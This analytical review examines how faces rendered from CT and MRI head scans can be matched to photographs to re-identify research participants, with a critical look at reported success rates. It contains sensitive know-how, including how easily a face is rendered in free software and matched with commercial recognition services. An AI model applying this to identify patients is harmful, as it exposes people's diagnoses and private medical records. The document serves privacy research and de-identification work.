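# Matching Faces Reconstructed from CT and MRI Scans to Photographs: Success Rates and Real-World Applicability

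## How a head scan becomes a face that can be matched

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produce three-dimensional images of the inside of the body. Hospitals scan heads to look for strokes, tumours and injuries. Research groups scan them to study ageing, dementia and the healthy brain, and many share the scans with other researchers or post them on open websites. Before sharing, they usually delete the name, scan date and identification number from the file, but the face often remains in the images. Anyone who has such a file can use free software to reconstruct the face and then look for it among photographs of named people. A correct match links the scan to the person's name again, which researchers call re-identification.

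Head scans differ from other brain data because they include the face. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) rated 34 types of data and classed only one type as identifiable, unaltered structural MRI and CT, which are the ordinary scans that show anatomy. Brains also differ from person to person, and software can often tell that two scans show the same brain. But hardly any public collection of brain scans has names attached, while named photographs of faces are common on the web.

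Face-recognition software correctly matched 27.5 percent of cases in a 2012 CT test and up to 98 percent in MRI tests in the 2020s. The tests were quite different, and understanding what each one measured requires some knowledge of both the imaging and the software.

### What the scanner records

During a CT scan, an X-ray tube circles the head while detectors on the far side measure how much of the beam gets through. A computer uses measurements from many angles to work out how strongly each small block of the head absorbs X-rays. MRI uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water and fat, give off a faint radio signal. The computer then works out how much signal comes from each block. Both methods produce a file containing a three-dimensional grid of these blocks, called voxels, with one number for each. A voxel in a detailed MRI scan is about 1 mm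 on each side.

Brain scans capture the skin incidentally, because it surrounds the brain and contrasts sharply with air. Air absorbs almost no X-rays and gives off almost no MRI signal, so the numbers in the grid jump where the air stops and the head begins. If the scanned region extends far enough forward and down, that jump traces the forehead, nose, lips and chin. However, the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023), an expert group's advice on sharing medical images, notes that a standard hospital CT of the brain may well leave out part of the face and sample the rest coarsely.

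### From a grid of numbers to a portrait

To find the surface, a program uses a cut-off value between those for air and skin. It treats every voxel above the cut-off as head and every voxel below it as air, then builds a mesh of tiny triangles along the boundary. Some programs skip the mesh and instead send imaginary rays from a virtual camera through the grid, giving each value a colour and a degree of transparency so that air is invisible and skin is opaque. With either method, noise outside the head can appear as specks in front of the face, which the user removes by adjusting the settings.

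The bare surface has no markings or shading, so the program adds a virtual lamp. Skin facing the lamp appears brighter than skin turned away from it, which makes the nose and brow visible. The virtual camera then projects the lit surface onto a flat picture called the face rendering.

The lighting and camera are simulated, so one scan can yield as many pictures as the user wants. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, made ten pictures per scan with random lighting and viewpoints. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, made 81. More pictures make it more likely that one will have a pose and lighting similar to those in a given photograph.

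This process takes little skill. In *Re-identification of anonymised MRI head images with publicly available software* (Steeg, Bohrer and colleagues, 2024), someone with a biomedical background but no training in radiology or image computing rendered the scans in 3D Slicer, a free program for medical images. The program's ready-made MRI settings produced no recognisable face, but a setting meant for CT images of bone produced a lifelike one, which the user saved as a screenshot. Making and saving a picture took about two minutes.

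### What the portrait keeps, lacks and distorts

According to Schwarz and colleagues, a rendering from MRI largely preserves the shapes and relative sizes of the facial features, which face-recognition software relies on. It contains no hair, including eyebrows and beards, because hair holds too little water to give much of a signal in a standard MRI scan. Skin colour, freckles and lip colour are also missing because the numbers in the grid measure hydrogen or X-ray absorption, not pigment. Any colour in the picture is added by the rendering program. Prakaashana and colleagues reduced the difference between renderings and photographs by converting the photographs to black and white.

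Other differences come from how people lie in the scanner. They are on their backs with their eyes shut and their faces slack, and their cheeks sink back. Ear protection and the padding or housing around the head press on the soft tissue, which made the head look dented around the ears in Steeg and colleagues' renderings. A typical web photograph shows the person upright, with open eyes and often a smile.

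The harm these distortions do depends on where they fall on the face. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (Clunie, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that one presenter described the eyebrow ridge as the most important part of the face for modern recognition software. The ridge is bone under thin skin, so lying down should hardly move it. This may partly explain why software can work with pictures that look rather ghostly to people, though the workshop summary does not make that connection.

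### How software scores and ranks faces

*Development of a defacing algorithm*, a study of CT scans from cancer patients, describes the steps that face-recognition software follows. First, a detector finds and crops the face in the picture. Even this first step can fail on a rendering. The study tested every detector in a free software library and chose one that found all 140 faces in its unaltered scans.

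A neural network then turns the cropped face into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Individual numbers have no simple meaning such as "width of nose". Developers train the network on large collections of photographs until it produces similar embeddings for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people, whatever the pose, lighting or expression.

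The last step compares the two lists of numbers. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. With lists of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0. Vendors of commercial products often keep their methods secret and use their own scales, so scores from different programs cannot be compared directly.

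To search, the software compares one picture, the probe, with every picture in a labelled set, the gallery, and sorts the entries by similarity score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public tests of such searches. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) illustrates the output with an invented ranked list: Pat (3.142), Bob (2.998) and Ben (1.602). Pat leads Bob only narrowly. A low score does not rule out a match, because a poor picture of the right person also gets a low score.

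### The measures, with ten faces

Suppose ten volunteers each have a head scan and a photograph. A researcher makes a rendering from each scan, labels it with the volunteer's name, and uses the ten renderings as the gallery and the ten photographs as probes. *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* reports a test of this size, in which 91 people matched MRI images of ten individuals to their photographs.

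The software ranks all ten renderings for each photograph. Suppose it ranks the correct rendering first for seven photographs, between second and fifth for two, and eighth for one. The rank-1 match rate, the share of photographs whose correct rendering comes first, is then 70 percent. The top-five rate, the share whose correct rendering is among the first five, is 90 percent. Both should be compared with the chance rate, which is what random ordering would produce on average. It is one divided by the gallery size for rank 1 and five divided by the gallery size for the top five, so a gallery of ten has a top-five chance rate of 50 percent. Long lists from small galleries can make a method look much better than it is. For example, the chance rate for a "top 50" list in a gallery of 84 is about 60 percent.

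So far the researcher knows that every photograph has a counterpart in the gallery. This is a closed-set test, so the software never has to decide whether the person is there. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) explains that academic benchmarks usually take this form because researchers build the galleries to contain every probe. Real searches mostly lack that guarantee, and *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) also points out this mismatch.

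Adding photographs of twenty strangers who never had a scan turns the test into an open-set search, in which the right answer may be "no match". Software that always returns the best entry will wrongly name one of the ten volunteers for every stranger. NIST notes that, in its own tests, a system that always returns a fixed number of candidates has a false-positive rate of 100 percent.

The usual remedy is a threshold, a minimum score below which the software reports no match. Suppose the researcher sets it at 0.6, and four of the twenty strangers still reach that score with somebody in the gallery. Suppose also that two of the seven correct top matches scored below 0.6, so the software no longer reports them.

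| Measure | Count in the example | Result | Chance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank-1 match rate, closed set | 7 of 10 volunteers | 70% | 10% |
| Top-five rate, closed set | 9 of 10 volunteers | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate without a threshold | 20 of 20 strangers | 100% | – |
| False-positive rate with a threshold of 0.6 | 4 of 20 strangers | 20% | – |
| Correct top match that also reaches 0.6 | 5 of 10 volunteers | 50% | – |

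The same software on the same ten scans therefore gives 70 or 50 percent, depending on whether it is allowed to say "no match".

Choosing a threshold is harder than the example suggests, because scores drop when picture quality drops. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using good police photographs, then blurred the probe images or cut their resolution. As quality worsened, the share of people in the gallery whom the system accepted fell below 2 percent, although it still rejected nearly everyone who was absent. They did not test face renderings, but a rendering differs from a photograph in more ways than blur, so a threshold tuned on photographs could easily be wrong for scans.

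### Two directions of search

A search can start from the photograph or from the scan. In a photo-to-scan search, someone has a photograph of a named person and looks for that person among a study's scans to find their record. For example, a neighbour, employer or insurer might hear that a woman is in a dementia study and get hold of the scans it shares with outside researchers. Her social media photos would be the probes, and the faces rendered from the scans of a few hundred or a few thousand participants would be the gallery.

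The record's contents depend on the study. Schwarz and colleagues list diagnoses, cognitive test scores, genetic data, biomarkers (laboratory or imaging signs of disease) and the results of other scans. Pernet and colleagues point out that if everyone in a study has the same illness, knowing that a person took part reveals their diagnosis.

In a scan-to-photo search, someone has an unnamed scan and any attached medical data, and wants to identify the person scanned. The face rendered from the scan is the probe, and the gallery is a large collection of photographs, such as the index of a web face search engine. The searcher might be a reporter who wants to identify any one participant to show that a hospital's "anonymous" data are not anonymous, or a criminal who wants to put names to medical histories. Steeg and colleagues mention identity theft, insurance fraud and exclusion from insurance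 as possible consequences.

Clunie and colleagues call photo-to-scan matching "population-to-sample" and scan-to-photo matching "sample-to-population." The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* uses terms from research on statistical confidentiality for the same two directions. A "prosecutor" attack targets a specific person known to be in the data, and a "journalist" attack compares the sample with the population at large.

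Photo-to-scan matching is much easier than scan-to-photo matching, according to the presentation that Clunie and colleagues summarise. The gallery can be as small as the study itself, whereas a scan-to-photo search may have to cover the population of a whole country or more. Photo-to-scan matching is also easier to test. A realistic scan-to-photo experiment needs volunteers who agree to have their scanned faces uploaded to commercial search services, and large collections of photographs, which are hard to find for the elderly people who take part in many brain studies. Most of the well-known success rates therefore come from photo-to-scan tests.

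A search in either direction can be closed-set or open-set. If the neighbour has only a rumour to go on, the search is open-set because the woman may not be in the study. If she isn't, the best-scoring scan belongs to somebody else, and the neighbour would mistake that person's diagnosis for hers.

### What a percentage depends on

A match rate alone omits most of what a reader needs to judge it. The MIDI report criticizes articles on data sharing for quoting Schwarz and colleagues' 83 percent match rate without addressing how it applies to the real world. Pernet and colleagues similarly warn that the rates of 92 to 98 percent for commercial software are not the probability of re-identification under realistic conditions, because every MRI scan in that test had a known corresponding photograph.

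Gallery size matters because every extra face is another chance of a lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence from ordinary photographs. As a gallery grows, the highest scores among the wrong people rise slowly, while the scores of the right people barely change. In one of the studies it cites, with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, the rank-1 rate fell by roughly the same amount each time the gallery grew by the same factor. People of the same sex and ethnic group as the probe cause most of this drop, so adding men to a gallery hardly affects a search for a woman.

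Searching a gallery that covers a whole country requires extremely accurate software. NIST calculates that with 12 million people in the gallery, a false-positive rate of 0.25 percent allows only about one error in five billion single comparisons. A test with one or two hundred volunteers cannot show whether software reaches that accuracy on face renderings.

The source of the photographs also matters. Schwarz and colleagues took five photographs of each person from slightly different angles, within three months of the scan, and added up the scores for all five. A stranger's pictures on the web may be ten years old, badly lit or taken from the side. The age of a picture alone can make matching much harder. In NIST's tests, which compared photographs with photographs, a gap of up to 18 years between two pictures of a person caused considerably more misses than enlarging the gallery to 12 million.

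Some tests use no photographs. *Reproducibility of Facial Information in Three-Dimensional Reconstructed Head Images* reports a match rate of 100 percent for CT scans with slices 2 mm thick, but the software had learned the faces from other renderings. Both sides of the comparison lacked hair and skin colour, so the result shows how well faces can still be matched when slices are thicker, but not how often the software would match a rendering to a photograph.

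## Experiments with human viewers

Researchers first tested whether people could recognise reconstructed faces because of a question in US law. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance act, lists "full face photographic images and other comparable images" among the identifiers that must be removed before data are used for research. Whether a face rendering is "comparable" depends largely on whether anyone can recognise a person from it. *Patients can be identified based on 3D reconstructions*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the radiology researcher Eliot Siegel took up the problem after a lawyer at the US National Cancer Institute suggested that archiving head scans would break the rule. Siegel found no measured success rate in the literature, so he decided to produce one.

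### Picking a CT face out of a line-up

*Observer success rates for identification of 3D surface reconstructed facial images* (Chen, Siddiqui and colleagues, including Siegel, 2007) described a plan to render faces from CT scans and have viewers match them to photographs. *3D surface-rendered facial images a poor substitute for digital photos* (Ridley, 2007) reported the first results, presented at a conference three months later. Ten patients had both a CT face and a photograph, and 42 others supplied only photographs, as decoys. Thirty-five viewers tried to match each CT face to a photograph or decide that the right photograph was missing, and 56.4 percent of their answers were correct. Chen found this surprisingly poor, because viewers had unlimited time and the people photographed varied in sex, age and ethnicity.

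The full study, published in 2014, was larger. It used CT faces from 29 patients who had needed scans of their sinuses or brain arteries, along with photographs of those patients and of 150 other people. The 149 viewers were 52 radiologists and radiology trainees, 53 other health workers and 44 people from outside health care. Each viewer got 58 questions on a web page. Each question showed one CT face and five photographs, and the viewer chose a photograph or "none of the above". Every CT face appeared twice, once with the patient's photograph among the five and once without it.

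According to AuntMinnie, viewers answered 61 percent of all questions correctly, scoring 88 percent when the right photograph was shown and 50 percent when it was not. These figures are inconsistent, since half the questions were of each kind and the two scores average 69 percent. This may be because the 88 percent excludes answers in which a viewer chose the wrong photograph when the right one was shown. If the other two figures are correct, viewers found the right photograph in about 72 percent of the questions that contained it.

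Siegel called the overall result "not much better than a coin flip", but a coin flip is an odd comparison. Choosing at random among the six answers would score 17 percent, while always choosing "none of the above" would score 50 percent overall. The viewers clearly got some information from the renderings. They did poorly when the patient's photograph was missing, picking a stranger half the time. In open-set search terms, that is a false-positive rate of 50 percent with only five photographs to choose from.

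The line-ups were also fairly easy. Siegel said that in most questions the photographs differed in sex and ethnicity, so a viewer could often rule out several of the five at a glance. A line-up of five women of the same age and ethnic group would presumably have produced lower scores.

Viewers' age made little difference to how well they did. In the 2007 results, the p-value for age was 0.60, meaning that if age had no effect, a difference at least as large would still appear in about 60 percent of such tests. For the 2014 study, Health Imaging's *Guess who?* describes a weak decline in accuracy among older viewers, while AuntMinnie reports no statistically significant effect of age, sex or ethnicity. The two reports are compatible, because a weak trend among 149 people could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also recorded how long each match took, but gave no figure in their 2007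 abstract.

### What "40 percent" counts

The best-known result from human viewers comes from MRI scans. In *Facial recognition from volume-rendered magnetic resonance imaging data*, Prior, Brunsden and colleagues (2009) took scans from existing research collections and asked viewers to pair the rendered faces with 40 photographs. This line-up was much longer than Chen's, with a chance rate of 2.5 percent.

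Over 40 faces, a guesser should therefore get one right on average. Some guessers will do better by luck, so the researchers needed a pass mark that guessers would seldom reach, and chose four correct out of 40. If each guess is independent, the probability of exactly *k* correct answers is C(40, *k*) × (1/40)^*k* × (39/40)^(40−*k*), where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* faces are matched correctly.

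| Correct answers out of 40 | Probability for a guesser |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.3% |
| 1 | 37.3% |
| 2 | 18.6% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.7% |

A viewer who guesses would therefore pass about 2 percent of the time, or 1.9 percent if viewers may use each photograph only once.

Forty percent of the viewers passed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 52 percent, which implies roughly 70 viewers. Prior and colleagues found the pass rate significantly higher than a null value of 10 percent (P < 0.001). The 10 percent appears to be the pass mark, four out of 40, reused as a share of viewers. If everyone had been guessing, only about 2 percent would have passed, so the test was stricter than necessary. Its conclusion, that many viewers could match MRI faces to photographs better than chance, still holds.

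The 40 percent of viewers who passed needed to match only four of the 40 faces, so the pass rate does not show how many faces viewers matched on average. Passing viewers matched between 4 and 40 faces, and the other 60 percent matched at most three, so the average match rate over all viewers could be anything from 4 to 44.5 percent. If the failing viewers were guessing, the passing viewers would have needed to match 38 or 39 faces on average for the overall rate to reach 40 percent, which is hard to believe given that the heads they saw were grey and hairless.

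The 40 percent from 2009 is the share of raters who beat chance, and Schwarz and colleagues described it correctly in 2019. So did *Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2021), which reported that "only 40% of volunteers" did better than random. But the summary of the 2023 National Cancer Institute workshop by Clunie and colleagues, in a passage about a talk by Schwarz's own team, calls it "40% match rates" and puts it beside the 27.5 and 98 percent for early and recent software. This makes it look as if people in 2009 did better than the early software and less than half as well as today's. The figures aren't comparable, because the 40 percent is a share of viewers and the software figures are shares of faces.

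*Preventing facial recognition when rendering MR images of the head* (Budin, Zeng and colleagues, 2008), a viewer study from the year before, did count faces. It required viewers to choose a match every time and concluded that about 30 percent of individuals were at risk of recognition from unaltered MRI renderings. The study also suggests that some faces are much easier to recognise than others, since viewers consistently recognised one person even after the researchers had distorted the face as far as their method allowed. An average match rate, even a correctly reported one, would not show this difference between individuals.

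### Nine raters and six people

Most later viewer tests evaluated programs that remove or alter the face before a scan is shared. *A comparative study between state‐of‐the‐art MRI deidentification and AnonyMI* (Mikulan, Russo and colleagues, 2021) tested matching in both directions, from photograph to scan and from scan to photograph. In one experiment, 31 viewers saw a photograph for three seconds and then picked one of four altered MRI faces, all of the same sex. In the other, 24 viewers saw four photographs and then had ten seconds to pick the one that matched an altered MRI face. Accuracy was close to the chance level of 25 percent.

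*Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts* (Theyers, Zamyadi and colleagues, 2021) included people whom the viewers knew, which earlier studies had not done. Six volunteers aged 46 to 64 had MRI scans on up to 12 machines. Nine raters knew three of the volunteers personally, for 3.9 years on average, but the standard deviation was 5.7 years, so the acquaintance must have been slight in some cases. The raters received photographs of the three volunteers they knew and one stranger. The other two volunteers served as unknowns.

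The raters first viewed 108 images of heads from which software had removed the face and ears, with each head shown from three angles. They could choose one of the four photographs, "none of the four" or "can't identify". Depending on the program used, they chose "can't identify" for 69 to 83 percent of the images and identified 4.3 to 13.6 percent correctly. When they gave any other answer than "can't identify", they were right 25 to 51 percent of the time.

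The raters next viewed renderings of the same people's unaltered scans. They identified 64.9 percent correctly, got about a quarter wrong, and declined to judge the other 10.3 percent. They said they had relied mostly on the nose and eyes. Theyers and colleagues also tried Microsoft's face-recognition service, which could not detect a face in these renderings, perhaps because of the scan quality or because the scanner's head coil had squashed the soft tissue.

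The 64.9 percent is still a weak basis for any general estimate. With only six heads in the test, raters could narrow down the answer by elimination, and they had already answered 108 questions about the same six people before they reached the unaltered scans. They could also use what they knew about three of them. Theyers and colleagues did not report the results for familiar and unfamiliar people separately, so an average of about 65 percent could mean that raters recognised everyone they knew and 30 percent of the strangers, or that knowing someone made no difference.

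### What changes when the viewer knows the person

Chen and colleagues concluded that most people may find CT faces hard to match "with known faces" unless they can see the person or a photograph at the same time. Their experiment could not show this, because every question included photographs and so tested how well viewers compare two pictures. It did not test whether a friend or colleague would recognize a face from memory.

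A viewer comparing a rendering with a single photograph of a stranger has to guess which differences come from the camera, the expression or the scanner, and which mean the images show different people. A colleague of the person scanned has seen the face from many angles, tired and laughing, with and without glasses, so knows much better how it can vary.

Missing hair may also hinder viewers who don't know the subject more than those who do. NA-MIC's *Mbirn*, a web page describing an early face-removal program for MRI, cites research finding that people recognise familiar faces more by the eyes, nose and mouth than by the hair, ears and outline of the face, but rely on both groups of features equally for unfamiliar faces. A hairless rendering therefore keeps more of what an acquaintance uses, so the program's developers warned that an MRI face could be identifiable "particularly if the subject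 is familiar".

Fysh, Trifonova and colleagues (2021), in *Avatars with faces of real people*, measured recognition by acquaintances directly, although with a different kind of scan. They recorded the faces of 120 people with a handheld 3D scanner and put them on animated figures in a virtual room. Fifteen current and former staff of a university psychology department watched the figures come in one at a time. The viewers had no photographs to compare and no shortlist of names. A recognition counted only if the viewer gave a name or a fact that picked out that person. Each viewer knew about 45 of the 120 people on average and recognised 87.6 percent of those they knew, only slightly below the 91.9 percent they recognised from ordinary photographs.

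Unlike CT and MRI faces, these scans included skin texture and colour, and the people sat upright with their eyes open, so 87.6 percent is probably closer to an upper limit for hospital scans than to a realistic estimate. A second experiment by Fysh and colleagues complicates the argument about familiarity. Twenty other staff members judged whether a figure and a photograph, shown side by side, were of the same person. On matching pairs, they were right 98.6 percent of the time for people they knew and 96.9 percent for strangers. Familiarity therefore made little difference to recognising a match when the scan was this good and the photograph came from the same session. Much of the trouble that viewers had with CT and MRI faces may come from what the renderings lack. These experiments don't show how far familiarity makes up for that.

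Strangers' poor scores are not good grounds for reassuring patients that people who know them would fail to recognise their scans. A research assistant who opens a scan and sees a neighbour's face needs no photograph, gallery or software, and may already know that the neighbour has been ill. But viewers can only recognise people they know in this way, so identifying everyone in a collection of scans would require a person or software able to match unfamiliar faces.

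## Software tests with small sets of faces

The group that tested viewers on CT faces also ran the first published test of software. In *Facial recognition software success rates* (2012), Mazura, Juluru, Chen, Siegel and colleagues used Picasa, Google's program for organising photographs. Picasa could find the faces in a user's pictures and suggest which ones showed the same person. Google had not designed Picasa for medical images.

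### Twenty-nine CT faces in Picasa

Mazura and colleagues took frontal photographs of 29 people who had a CT scan of the head, and rendered a face from each scan. In the first phase, Picasa compared the rendered faces with only the 29 photographs. The researchers added 50 photographs of other people in each of the next three phases, for a total of 179. The CT faces were probably the same ones that the 149 viewers judged, since both studies had 29 patients with scans of the sinuses or brain arteries and 150 additional photographs.

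Picasa detected a face in 28 of the 29 renderings (96.6 percent) and linked eight to the right photograph, for a published match rate of 27.5 percent. The true rate is very uncertain because so few people were tested. Mazura and colleagues gave an upper 95 percent confidence limit of 40.1 percent, and a standard two-sided interval (Wilson's formula) runs from about 15 to 46 percent.

Adding photographs made no difference. Diagnostic Imaging's *Reconstructions of radiologic facial images could strip away patient privacy* (2010), a report on a conference talk by Mazura, gives the same 27.5 percent for every phase. Picasa also made no wrong matches, although in the last phase it could have matched each rendering to any of 178 wrong photographs, which made about 5,200 possible wrong pairings in all. The senior author, Krishna Juluru, confirmed in AuntMinnie's *Can facial recognition software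 identify patients based on 3D facial images* that every match Picasa made was right.

The program made eight correct matches, no wrong ones and 21 non-matches, so it was evidently using a threshold. That would also explain why the match rate held steady as the directory grew. The eight successful renderings must have scored well above the threshold, and 150 strangers were too few to include anyone who scored higher.

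The 27.5 percent is therefore the share of renderings whose correct match reached Picasa's threshold, not a rank-1 match rate. Picasa may also have scored the right photograph highest for many of the other 21 people, but the researchers could not see matches below the threshold. Later experiments required the software to return a best match every time. When articles compare 27.5 percent with 83 or 98 percent, part of the increase comes from this change of rules, but the published figures do not show how much.

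Chen's human viewers had identified far more of the people but often picked a stranger, whereas Picasa made no wrong matches. Its true error rate could still be nearly 10 percent, because the test included only 29 renderings. Every person in the test also had a photograph in the directory, so the test didn't show how often Picasa would wrongly match someone who was absent.

Mazura and colleagues also ran a control in which Picasa compared each of the 29 photographs with an identical copy of itself, and it matched them all. This confirms that the program was working, but the test was easy because two copies of one file contain the same pixels. A second photograph of each person, taken on another day, would have been a more useful control. If Picasa had matched only half of those, much of its trouble with the CT faces would have come from its general weakness at recognising people. Without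 such a control, nobody can tell how many of the failures were due to the renderings and how many to the program.

After Mazura's talk, an audience member objected that the danger might be overstated, because the software had succeeded in only one case in three under perfect conditions and real photographs show beards, glasses and faces in profile. Mazura replied that governments were standardising portraits, citing passport and driving-licence databases. Juluru added that purpose-built software might do much better than a consumer program.

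*Assessment of accuracy and recognition of three-dimensional computerized forensic craniofacial reconstruction*, a small forensic study from 2018, also used Picasa. It tested the software on four people's CT faces and on faces that the researchers had modelled on the skulls. Picasa recognized three of the four CT faces and left the other unnamed. With a sample of four, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 95 percent, so the result is only weak evidence of an improvement on eight out of 29.

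### The Mayo Clinic experiment of 2019

An experiment at the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital and research centre in Minnesota, changed the debate. Schwarz and colleagues recruited 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 from the clinic's studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, choosing similar numbers of men and women in each decade of age. All 84 had recently had a three-dimensional FLAIR scan on the same model of MRI scanner. This type of MRI scan suppresses the signal from the fluid around the brain so that damaged tissue stands out.

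The experiment was a photo-to-scan search, and the procedure had five steps:

1. A program chose the cut-off between air and head for each scan with Otsu's method, which picks the value that leaves the voxels on either side of it as uniform as possible. It then deleted specks floating free of the head. In some MRI scans, the tip of the nose falls outside the imaged region and shows up behind the head, so the program also looked for stray noses and put them back.
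2. It turned the surface into 81 pictures with different lighting and camera angles, and picked ten at random.
3. The researchers entered the ten pictures of each person into Microsoft Azure's face-recognition service, which anyone could use at the time. This gave a gallery of 84 faces, all made from scans.
4. They photographed each volunteer five times with an iPad, indoors. The volunteer looked straight at the camera, then about 10 degrees up, down, left and right. These photographs were the probes.
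5. For each photograph, Azure returned the 50 most similar faces in the gallery with a confidence score for each. The researchers added up each face's scores over the volunteer's five photographs, and the face with the highest total was the match.

Schwarz and colleagues describe entering the renderings as "training" the software, but Microsoft had already trained the neural networks. Entering the renderings only gave the service the set of 84 people to choose from and did not change how it measured faces.

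The last step helped more than it may seem to. The table gives invented scores comparing one woman's photographs with her own scan and with two other people's scans.

| Photograph | Her own scan | Scan B | Scan C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight ahead | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Down | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Left | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Right | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
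| Total | 2.74 | 2.34 | 2.35 |

Two of the five photographs match a stranger's scan best, but her own scan ranks first by a wide margin when the scores are added, because each of those two photographs matched a different stranger. Adding scores cancels errors that depend on the angle, but it doesn't help against a real lookalike, who scores well in every picture. The published rates count people rather than photographs, so they would probably have been lower with only one photograph of each person.

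Azure ranked the correct scan first for 70 of the 84 volunteers, or 83 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 74 to 90 percent). Guessing would produce one correct match on average. The correct scan was among the top five for 80 volunteers, or 95 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected from guessing. Those 80 include ten of the 14 volunteers for whom Azure ranked the wrong scan first.

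Because the procedure always attaches a name to a scan, a real searcher would have opened another participant's medical record in those 14 cases, or one out of six. The searcher could not have told from the match rate alone which records were wrong. Looking through the top five matches by eye or checking the recorded ages could have helped, but Schwarz and colleagues were testing only the software.

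### What helped the software and what hindered it

Several conditions made matching easier than a searcher could expect. No scan was more than three months older than the photographs, so the faces had hardly aged. The photographs were sharp, evenly lit and nearly frontal. The scans were detailed, with voxels of 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.2 mm, and the researchers used FLAIR scans because they produced more recognisable faces than the more common T1-weighted scans. In the 2021 follow-up, Schwarz and colleagues explain that they chose these conditions to find out what a highly skilled and motivated person could achieve.

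The mix of volunteers also made matching easier. The 84 volunteers' ages covered six decades, so if the groups were equal, each combination of sex and decade had only seven people. The gallery would then have had about six other women close in age to a woman of 65, and the other 77 faces would have been men or people of clearly different ages. A dementia study with 84 women in their seventies would be a much harder test for the same software.

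The test was also closed-set, which is often but not always unrealistic. Schwarz (2023), in the slide presentation *Face Recognition and De-Identification of Research Brain Images with mri_reface*, lists possible motives for identifying a scan. The first is a son or daughter wanting to know whether a parent's brain contains deposits of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. That person knows the parent is in the study and can take as many good photographs as they like. For relatives, the Mayo conditions are fairly realistic, except that the gallery would usually be larger.

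Matching was also harder because Microsoft had built the software for photographs, not for hairless renderings. The iPad pictures still showed the volunteers' hair, since the researchers cropped out only the background and torso. In November 2025, the study *Development of a defacing algorithm* reported that its researchers knew of no face-recognition program trained on faces rendered from CT. A program trained on pairs of renderings and photographs might well do better than Azure did in 2019, though such pairs are scarce.

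The researchers also withheld sex and age from Azure, which had only the faces to work from. Research databases normally record both, so someone looking for a woman of 65 could skip the scans of young men. In this gallery, sex and age alone would have cut the 84 candidates to about seven.

These results depended on good renderings. Microsoft's service found no faces in Theyers and colleagues' renderings but detected all 157 in the Mayo team's 2021 test. The difference probably comes from the scans and the care taken in rendering, such as choosing the cut-off automatically and removing specks.

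### From 83 to 98 percent

The Mayo team repeated the experiment several times, mostly to provide a baseline for testing programs that remove or replace the face. In the 2021 paper, Azure matched 153 of 157 people, or 97 percent. *Face recognition from research brain PET* (Schwarz and colleagues, 2022) reported match rates of 97 to 98 percent for the MRI scans of 182 volunteers, far above the rates for the same people's CT and PET scans. Schwarz's slides give the exact counts as 178 of 182 with FLAIR scans and 176 of 182 with T1-weighted ones. *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection* (Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues, January 2025) reported 203 matches out of 207, or 98.1 percent.

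The largest increase, from 83 to 97 percent, came between two tests that differed in several ways. Microsoft had released a more accurate recognition model, recognition_02. The researchers had also added 73 volunteers, which nearly doubled the gallery, and accepted scans up to six months old instead of three. Schwarz and colleagues say that, apart from the new model, they tested recognition as they had before.

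The larger gallery and the older scans should have made the task harder, if they had any effect. Unusually recognisable faces among the new volunteers could explain at most part of the improvement. The second test included all 84 original volunteers and had only four failures altogether, so the software must have matched at least 80 of the original 84, compared with 70 two years earlier, despite having almost twice as many candidates to choose from.

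The new model is the best explanation for most of the gain of ten people among the same 84, assuming there were no unreported changes to the rendering or photographs. The case most favourable to luck is that the old model had matched all four people whom the new one missed. The new model would then have gained 14 matches and lost four. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3 percent of the time. In every other case, luck is even less likely.

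The jump from Picasa's 27.5 percent is much harder to explain. In slides, Schwarz credits recent advances in face recognition, citing a finding that the industry's software became about 20 times better at matching photographs between 2013 and 2018. That figure presumably refers to errors, since a match rate of 27.5 percent can't rise twentyfold. Better software must have helped a great deal, but between the Picasa and Mayo tests, researchers also switched from CT to MRI, from one photograph to five, from searching photographs with a scan to searching scans with a photograph, and from a threshold to a forced choice. The type of scan was probably not the main obstacle, since Azure matched 78 percent of the Mayo volunteers' CT scans. The effect of the threshold is unknown.

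After 2021 the rate hardly moved. The three FLAIR or unspecified MRI results, 97.5, 97.8 and 98.1 percent, have confidence intervals that overlap almost completely:

| People in the gallery | Correct | Missed | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 (2019) | 70 | 14 | 74–90% |
| 157 (2021) | 153 | 4 | 94–99% |
| 182 (2022, FLAIR) | 178 | 4 | 94–99% |
| 207 (2025) | 203 | 4 | 95–99% |

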